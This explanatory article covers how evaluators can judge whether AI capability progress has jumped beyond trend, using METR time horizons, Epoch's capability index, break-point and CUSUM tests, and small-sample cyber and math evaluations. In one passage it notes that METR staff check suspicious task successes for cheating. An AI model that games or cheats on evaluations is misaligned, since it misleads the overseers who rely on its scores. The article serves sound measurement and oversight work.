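# Recognizing a sudden AI capability breakthrough under ambiguous evidence

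## What counts as a sudden jump, and who has to judge it

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than the earlier trend predicts. AI companies release new models every few months, and testers compare them mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as solving math problems or fixing software bugs, with a rule for scoring the answers. A new model usually scores slightly higher than its predecessor. Occasionally one scores much higher, and someone has to decide whether the increase is a breakthrough.

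The laboratory that built the model must choose whether to release it and behind what safeguards. An outside evaluator must choose what to tell the public, and a ministry may have to choose whether to intervene. They have days or perhaps weeks, and the better evidence often takes longer. The best-known test of how long a task AI models can manage comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, and one run of it takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's inquiry into whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

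### Four claims under one name

"Breakthrough" can mean four quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

A level shift is a one-off rise in capability, after which progress returns to its old speed. A slope change is a lasting change in the speed itself. Identifying either one requires a baseline, meaning the earlier trend fitted over a stated period, and results from later models. On the day a surprising model comes out, nobody can tell which has happened, because there is only one point above the baseline. Later results will run parallel to the baseline if it was a level shift, and the gap will keep growing if it was a slope change.

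The same progress can look like a level shift from outside a company and a slope change from inside it, because insiders see the later models first. In November 2026, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported. That estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), the blogger Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single step at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model of April 2026, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That reading fails once the internal models are included. Neither source is neutral, since the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a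 public index and Zvi had expected an acceleration all along, but the general point doesn't depend on them.

Whether a model has crossed a dangerous level of capability is a separate question. A capability threshold is a level, written down in advance, that triggers stated safeguards or decisions. A model exactly on trend can cross one, since steady progress eventually passes every level, and a model can be far above trend in olympiad mathematics without crossing any. Judging this requires a test of the particular ability and a threshold worded clearly enough to apply. Even then, the answer may remain uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers models that Anthropic had in July, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's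 early-warning threshold. METR made no stronger claim, even though it had read a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other internal data.

Another kind of jump is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most tasks. Evidence for AGI has to come from the subjects a model is worst at. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes generality as a floor, the baseline of ability beneath a model's spikes. A record on one benchmark reflects a spike and does not raise that floor.

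### Far ahead in one field, ordinary in another

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this unevenness "jaggedness" and propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while the human comparison group averaged 6.24. The model was 1.99 standard deviations above the average, in roughly the top 3% of that group. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% while people averaged 64.2%, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below the average, at about the bottom 16%.

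Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. The gain between the two models was therefore 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 1.49 on the puzzles. A tester with only the mathematics result would have reported a modest step, while one with only the puzzle result would have reported a leap. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration of their method, but relying on a single task can mislead testers in this way.

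Jaggedness comes partly from how companies train these systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Companies find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two results from METR's newest tests that fit this account. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Progress on the checkable tasks stayed exponential. A leap on checkable tasks is good evidence of progress on that kind of task, but it is still unclear how much carries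 over to others.

### Harness and time horizon

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and feeds results back to it. METR starts with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and its staff check suspicious successes for cheating before they publish a figure. If the harness improves between two models, the score can rise even though the underlying model is no better.

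METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and then fits a curve of each model's success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

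The unit is intuitive, but people often misread it. It describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. A January note by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026) cites an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A successor estimated at nine hours would appear to have nearly doubled the horizon, even though nine hours is within that interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the same odd tasks push all the estimates in the same direction. The horizon also depends heavily on the field. METR found similar values for mathematics, but values 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

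METR's task suite also has an upper limit. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models manage much shorter stretches of it. If he is right, a real jump in time horizon may still overstate what changed in practice.

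### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Any single benchmark is informative only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on it, and strong ones all score near the top. Testers call the second condition saturation: the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks together on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model. The method rests on one equation:

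score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that most closely reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if enough other results link them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI fixed both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

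In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection. In the equation, these scores correspond to α(C − D) values of 1.27 and −1.45. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15 per ECI point, a number invented for this example, the difficulty of Mock AIME is about 134 and that of FrontierMath is about 152. The example also includes two hypothetical later models, each ten ECI points above the one before.

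| Model | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (medium), Epoch's figures | 142 | 78% | 19% |
| Imagined model (arithmetic) | 152 | 94% | 51% |
| Imagined model (arithmetic) | 162 | 99% | 82% |

Both steps are the same size in capability, but they raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks, which the index is designed to correct for. On FrontierMath each step adds more than 30 percentage points, while on Mock AIME the first adds 16 and the second only about 5. FrontierMath scores more than doubled, but this doesn't mean that ability doubled.

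The method relies on a strong assumption, that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. In their own data, several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models tend to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index, the ECI, even if it is very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index is more useful for detecting a sudden gain in hacking ability, since the general index might barely move.

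### The missing unit

A deeper objection applies to every number so far. Calling something a big leap requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of improvement, as they do on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmark points clearly don't provide one, as the table above illustrates. Lewis contends that the ECI doesn't either, because its equal steps come from the S-curve that its designers picked. With a slope of 1, that curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

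How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on the unit. On METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis notes that this one version change added more minutes than all progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. It was also only about 1.3 doublings (calculated from the two horizons), and earlier models had already gone through many. Even doublings may be unequal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

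Epoch AI grants that neither an absolute ECI score nor a speed in points per year means anything by itself, but replies that a change in speed is still meaningful. If progress speeds up from 10 points a year to 20, for example, the slope ratio (the later speed divided by the earlier one) is 2. If every score is multiplied by seven and then increased by a hundred, the speeds become 70 and 140, but the ratio is still 2. Similarly, if water starts heating twice as fast, the rate doubles in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

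This works only if the new scale is a uniformly stretched or shifted version of the old one, and Lewis gives a reason to think it may not be. Progress on the ECI appears to have sped up in 2024, around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out at about the same time. Those benchmarks may separate reasoning models from one another unusually sharply, which would exaggerate the distances between them. Lewis concedes that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. Still, Epoch AI refits the ECI whenever new results come in, which can slightly change the scores of old models.

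The objection is strongest against claims about size, such as that a model is "twice as capable", and these are best dropped. It also weakens claims about a change of pace, but they deserve belief to the extent that the change also appears on other scales and on a set of benchmarks that stayed the same throughout. The objection mostly doesn't apply to threshold claims, because whether a model can break into a particular kind of network without help does not depend on anyone's choice of unit.

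### Two ways to be wrong, and three points of view

A judge can raise a false alarm by declaring a jump that did not happen, or miss a real jump by failing to declare it or declaring it too late. With the same evidence, a judge who demands more proof will raise fewer false alarms but miss more jumps, so the right amount of proof depends on how harmful each error is.

The answer also depends on what the judge can see. The laboratory sees the most, including its unreleased models, its training methods and the daily experience of its staff. But it sees its rivals mainly from outside, and it has a financial stake in the answer. Even people with inside access can remain unsure. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both Anthropic's own researchers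 and METR's significantly uncertain.

An outside evaluator has less at stake, but it normally sees only what the public sees and may lack the staff to assess every model. After its May update, METR still had no time horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A company can grant deeper access, as Anthropic did in the autumn, but the evaluator may then have evidence it cannot publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take a good part of METR's assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

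Governments often have the least access to the evidence. McCandlish wrote that policy makers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories. ETV Bharat reports that information about the technology and its risks has come primarily from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. An official who relied only on public models in the autumn of 2026 could reasonably have concluded that capabilities had stepped up once, in April, and that the pace of progress had not changed.

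## Testing whether progress has left its trend

A fairly simple statistical test can check the official's conclusion that capabilities stepped up once and the pace of progress stayed the same. The test requires only a list of models with their release dates and scores.

The analyst first chooses a series, such as the ECI or the time horizon. Most analysts keep only the models that set a record on the day they came out, because weaker and cheaper models appear all the time and would hide what is happening at the frontier. Time horizons go in as logarithms, which turn steady doubling into a straight line. The analyst then decides how far back the baseline should reach and fits a line that may bend once:

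capability = a + b₁t, up to the break date τ

capability = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ), after it

Here t is the date, b₁ is the speed of progress before the break and b₂ is the speed after it. A computer chooses the break date by fitting a line for each candidate date and keeping the date whose line leaves the smallest squared gaps to the actual scores. If the slope ratio, b₂ divided by b₁, exceeds a limit such as 2, the analyst reports an acceleration.

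The analyst should write down both the limit and the baseline before looking at the data. Anyone who has already seen a ratio of 1.8 can find reasons to prefer a limit of 1.7 or 2, and the choice of baseline can matter just as much.

### How the baseline changes the answer

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and published doubling times for three starting dates, on both the old and new tasks. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical case in which the best model has a five-hour horizon and progress continues at the new-task pace for six months.

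| Baseline starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Expected horizon after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 9.5 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 13 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 21 hours |

Suppose a model then arrives with a horizon of 15 hours. It is far ahead of the 2019 trend, slightly ahead of the 2023 trend and well behind the 2024 trend. Slope ratios also depend on the baseline. The pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the pace since 2019 but only 1.5 times the pace since 2023 (own calculation), so a threshold of 2 would flag an acceleration against the first baseline but not the second. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether progress has left its trend. The periods also overlap, so neither ratio is a proper before-and-after comparison.

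Long and short baselines both have drawbacks. A long one has more data but mixes eras in which companies built models quite differently. A short one describes the present better but may already include the acceleration the analyst is looking for, making it look normal. The baseline period may also have been unusual. METR warned in its November report on Anthropic that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, even ordinary progress afterwards would look fast. It is probably best to name one baseline in advance and publish its ratio alongside the ratios for the others.

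The table also shows that the measured trend depends on the tasks used. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, although the models are mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. An analyst who combined older models' scores on the old tasks with newer models' scores on the new tasks could find a break in the trend caused entirely by the change of tasks.

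The latest point in a series needs particular care because it strongly affects the estimated slope after the break and is often the least certain. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at the fastest pace in the table. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

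### Trying the test on invented data

Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether a test of this kind would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. There have been too few real accelerations to find out, so they simulated some.

Ho and colleagues simulated capability rising by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models. (On their original scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.) At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the rate suddenly jumped to a multiple of that. They scattered simulated models around this trend with random noise and created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. In their example settings, 600 models came out over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which give little information about a model's capability. The detector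 used only the remaining scores to estimate the models' capabilities, pick out the frontier models, fit a line with one break at an unknown date and check whether the slope ratio exceeded the limit.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, the detector picked up a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. When Ho and colleagues varied the conditions, noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up was detected only slightly sooner than a doubling.

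Detecting an acceleration within two to three months would be very useful, but it would probably take longer in practice. In the simulation, every model follows the frontier apart from noise, at least before the acceleration, whereas most real models are well behind it. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. That is one every seven or eight weeks, so three months would add only one or two points for fitting a slope. The simulated acceleration is also sudden. In a post about the method, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and may need methods designed for them.

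The larger problem was false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This happens partly because the detector searches many candidate dates for a break. A few models will often happen to do well after one of those dates, and a slope through a few points can be steep by luck. Some of the quick detections in the accelerating series were presumably luck too. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to monitor progress and prompt further investigation, and advise against treating its result as definitive.

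### How large a bend can chance produce?

A fixed limit on the slope ratio doesn't account for how noisy a particular series is. A better test estimates how often noise alone would produce a bend as convincing as the one in the data. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such a test on a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. For each possible break date, they fitted separate lines before and after it and measured how much better two lines fitted than one. They then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break, using the scatter around a single straight line, and searched each for a break in the same way, so the comparison accounts for the freedom to pick the date that makes a break look strongest.

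One measure, the "compute multiplier", showed a clear break. It is how much less computing power a model needs than the best human expert to reach the same result. It doubled every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and every 3 months after that. Noise alone would produce a break this strong less than 0.1% of the time. But Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by how good the final result was, regardless of the computing power used. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Noise would produce a break as strong as the strongest one in that measure about 12% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence.

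Claude Opus 5.5 finished with results 14% better than the experts' and needed less than half their computing power to match them. These findings are compatible because experiments bring smaller gains as a run goes on, so a model that ends up slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score long before. Whether progress "accelerated" therefore depends on whether the analyst cares about reaching a known result with less computing power or reaching a better result, and the analyst has to choose between them before running any test.

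The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break itself is clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples. In another 20%, it fell on GPT-5.4, released three months later.

### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran their detector on real benchmark scores from 2023 onwards. It placed a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.95, just under their limit of 2.

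Under the rule, this was not an acceleration. But ratios of 1.95 and 2.05 are practically the same evidence, and if the true ratio were exactly 2, about half of all unbiased estimates would fall below the limit. A limit equal to the acceleration one hopes to catch is therefore too strict to catch it reliably, but lowering it would raise the already high false positive rate. The result was fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024. They also note that METR's original work on time horizons found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

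People generally credit this acceleration to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. So either something else sped up progress that spring or the estimated date is wrong. Companies were changing several parts of their training methods in those years, which may have contributed. But the shape of the fitted line offers a simpler explanation, which depends on how scores changed when reasoning models arrived.

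### Letting later data choose the curve

A bent line is one of many curves that can fit the same points, and the choice of curve can reverse a forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits the growth in METR's time horizons into two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. In this analysis, progress in the underlying models began to slow just after the release of o1-preview, reasoning kept the total rising, and the total will level off soon without another breakthrough of similar size. METR's own curve, fitted to much the same data, keeps rising exponentially. METR's later tests still showed exponential progress on checkable tasks, so the plateau had not appeared by the autumn. The paper judged the curves by how closely they matched the data used to fit them, but a flexible curve can match that data closely and still predict poorly.

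Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test. Its analysts fitted each candidate curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict the later scores and recorded the errors. They then added the next observation to the early part and repeated the process until they ran out of data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after the fitted data ended.

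The analysts compared eight curves. Three used straight lines, either a single line, a line with at most one break, or two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five curved upward by varying amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They applied all eight to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with few attempts.

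They also prepared each series in four ways, partly because companies have been releasing models more often, and many small improvements can look like faster progress when every release counts equally. One version therefore filled in a value for every day between records. The main conclusions held in all four.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and across them the pair of independent lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast, so the evidence points to both a level shift and a slope change. The growth rate remains uncertain because several of the upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. The word "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Companies let models do more computation before answering, used more reinforcement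 learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI doesn't claim to separate the effects of these changes.

The separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models also explain why the fitted break falls in April 2024, before any reasoning model was released. In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and other models by 6. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above the other. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time. Extended backwards, Epoch AI's faster line crosses the slower one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out (arithmetic from the published trend values). A break in April 2024 is therefore about what we would expect if nothing unusual happened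 until September. Ho and colleagues used an earlier dataset, so the match is rough, but the early break is only weak evidence against the explanation that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

The same effect can mislead an analyst looking at a recent jump. If a single model raises the level and the series ends soon afterwards, a bent line will show the step as a steeper slope, and the slope ratio will exceed 1 even though the pace never changed. Allowing a gap between the two lines avoids this mistake, but the later line then needs several models of its own before its slope is reliable. An analyst in the autumn of 2024 had two or three reasoning models, too few to draw Epoch AI's second line with any confidence.

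WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its scores best and Epoch AI finding no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore have been confined to the kinds of task that companies trained for. The test may also have been too weak to detect one on WeirdML, which has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the old slope is poorly known.

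The first reading is worth taking seriously because the other three measures are so alike. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked. They also share many of the same models and some benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. On this evidence, progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024. The study had no suitable long series for work such as legal advice or management, so it offers little evidence about whether progress sped up there too.

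### What one flag is worth

When the detector reports an acceleration, the chance that it is right depends on the prior, which is how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose the prior is 10%, the test catches 90% of real accelerations, and the false positive rate is 38%, the average from the simulations by Ho and colleagues.

Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a real acceleration, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 342 of the 900 that contain none. Of these 432 flags, 90 are correct, so the probability that a flag is correct is about 21%. That is about double the 10% probability of a real acceleration before the test, but a flag is still nearly four times as likely to be false as correct.

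The absence of a flag is more informative. Of the 568 situations without one, only 10, or less than 2%, contain an acceleration. But this figure assumes that the test detects 90% of accelerations, and the test would miss many more if the data were noisy or the acceleration were only a few weeks old.

The next table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates and for a higher starting probability that progress has accelerated. It keeps the assumption that the test catches 90% of real accelerations.

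| False positive rate | Probability after a flag, prior 10% | Probability after a flag, prior 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 67% | 89% |
| 14% (lowest in the simulations) | 42% | 73% |
| 38% (average) | 21% | 50% |
| 54% (highest) | 16% | 42% |

People who disagree about a flag may therefore agree about the statistics. Someone who thought beforehand that an acceleration was fairly likely, perhaps because AI systems were already doing much of the research, can reasonably put its probability at 50% after the flag, while a sceptic puts it at 21%. Reducing the false positive rate helps both of them. A second flag from the same index a month later adds much less than it seems to, because it rests almost entirely on the same scores, so independent kinds of evidence are more useful.

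### Looking again every month

Laboratories and evaluators check for a break in the trend whenever a new model comes out, not just once as assumed so far, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Epoch AI publishes a range for each date within which the next record-setting model should fall if the trend continues. For 3 September 2026, the range was 162.0 to 170.8 ECI points, with a central value of 165.3. This is a 90% range, so a new record has a 5% chance of landing above it even if the trend hasn't changed.

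If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Checking four independent measures every month raises that chance to 91% over the year. Real checks share data and are not independent, so the true figures are lower, but they are still far above 5%.

One remedy is to make each check stricter. To keep the risk of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, each of the twelve checks would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%. A single model would then have to be very far ahead of the trend to trigger an alarm, and a run of moderately surprising models would never trigger one, even though the run as a whole might be strong evidence.

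Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that analyzes data as they arrive. A standard sequential method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the expected value over time. Engineers use it to detect when a factory process has drifted.

The analyst first fixes the baseline and calculates how far record-setting models usually fall from it. Call that the typical deviation. For each new record, the analyst divides its distance above the baseline by the typical deviation, which gives a surprise z. A model exactly on trend has z = 0, and one below the trend has a negative z. The running sum S starts at zero and changes with each record:

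new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

Subtracting the allowance k, often 0.5, at each step keeps small chance surprises from building up. The "max" keeps the sum from falling below zero. Without it, a long run of models that score below the trend would create a deficit that a real jump would first have to make up. When S exceeds an alarm level h, the analyst reports a departure from the trend.

Seven imagined records have surprises of 0.4, −0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4, 0.7 and 1.6. With k = 0.5, the sum stays at 0 for the first two and then rises to 0.6, 1.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.2. If h is 3, the five moderately good results in a row trigger the alarm at the seventh record. None of the seven was remarkable by itself, since the upper end of a 90% range is about 1.64.

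The choice of h determines the trade-off between delay and false alarms. The figures below are calculated from a standard approximation, assuming that k is 0.5, that surprises are independent and follow a bell curve, and that one record arrives every 53 days, the average spacing in Epoch AI's list. The real change in this example is a level shift of one typical deviation.

| Alarm level h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real shift |
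|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 5.7 years | 7.7 months |
| 3 | 17 years | 11 months |
| 4 | 49 years | 14.5 months |

A rule that tested each record separately, and was strict enough to give a false alarm only once in 17 years, would take about 21 months on average to detect the same shift, compared with nearly a year for the running sum. Larger changes can be detected much sooner. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, each record would be about 2 points further above the old trend than the one before. With an assumed typical deviation of 2 points and no noise, the first three surprises would be 1, 2 and 3, and the sum would reach 4.5 at the third record, passing an alarm level of 3 after about five months. That is slower than the two to three months in the simulations, but with far fewer false alarms.

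CUSUM works only if the baseline stays fixed. If an analyst refits the trend after every release, the new models raise the trend line and shrink the surprises when they should be growing. But with a fixed baseline, any error in the slope adds to every later surprise. If the true pace was 15 points a year and the analyst wrote down 14, the sum will eventually trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed. Forecasts also become less precise the further ahead they look. The range Epoch AI published for the start of 2027 is more than 10 points wide, compared with just under 9 for early September. The analyst therefore has to update the baseline from time to time, preferably on dates set in advance, but a slow enough acceleration can become part of the baseline undetected at each update.

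## Measurement errors that look like a jump

Every trend test relies on the scores being accurate. If the newest score is too high, or an older one too low, the fitted line will bend even though capability hasn't changed. An evaluator therefore has to check what else could explain the score before acting on an alarm.

### Too few runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Soon afterwards, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder contrasted the new result with "only 3 out of 10" for the old version.

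The success rate doubled, from three in ten runs to six in ten, but chance could easily explain the difference. If both versions were equally good, the nine successes would be scattered at random over the 20 runs, and a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, own calculation). Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, which would have required at least nine successes from the newer version. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

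The newer version may still be better. It also finished a second attack simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that later versions of a single model can noticeably change its estimates of what AI can do. That may well be right, but the doubling from three to six adds very little support. Ten runs are also too few to rank rival models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 completions in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's later post gives it 3 in 10, the same as the first version of Mythos.

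If a model completes the attack even once without cheating, that proves it can, whatever the error bar. But an older model that failed all ten attempts may still have been able to do it. A model with a 25% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so a step from "never" to "sometimes" can look sharper than it was.

The number of problems matters as much as the number of runs. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has had 43 problems since Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026. A model that solves 22 of them scores 51%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 65%. If two models score near 50% and the evaluator knows only their totals, the gap between them must be about 21 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

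Comparing the models problem by problem can help distinguish a real gain from chance. Suppose a new model solves seven more of the 43 problems than its predecessor, a gain of 16 points. If it solved eight problems that the old model missed and missed one that the old model solved, two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided only 4% of the time. If it gained fifteen and lost eight, the figure would be 21%, even though the net gain is the same. An evaluator should therefore ask for the results on each problem.

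Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it doesn't make the set of problems any larger. Most of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview are averages over five trials. On SWE-bench Multimodal, which tests whether models can fix software bugs using screenshots, those trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. For the USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic ran each of the six problems ten times. Mythos scored 97.6% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%. Random variation between runs can't explain a gap of 55 points, but six problems are too few to show much about mathematical ability in general.

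### Tasks that require every step to succeed

Many tests give credit only for a finished task. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ, assuming the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the attempt. The table shows the results for a 20-step task (own calculation).

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 100 steps | Chance of finishing the task |
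|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 90% |

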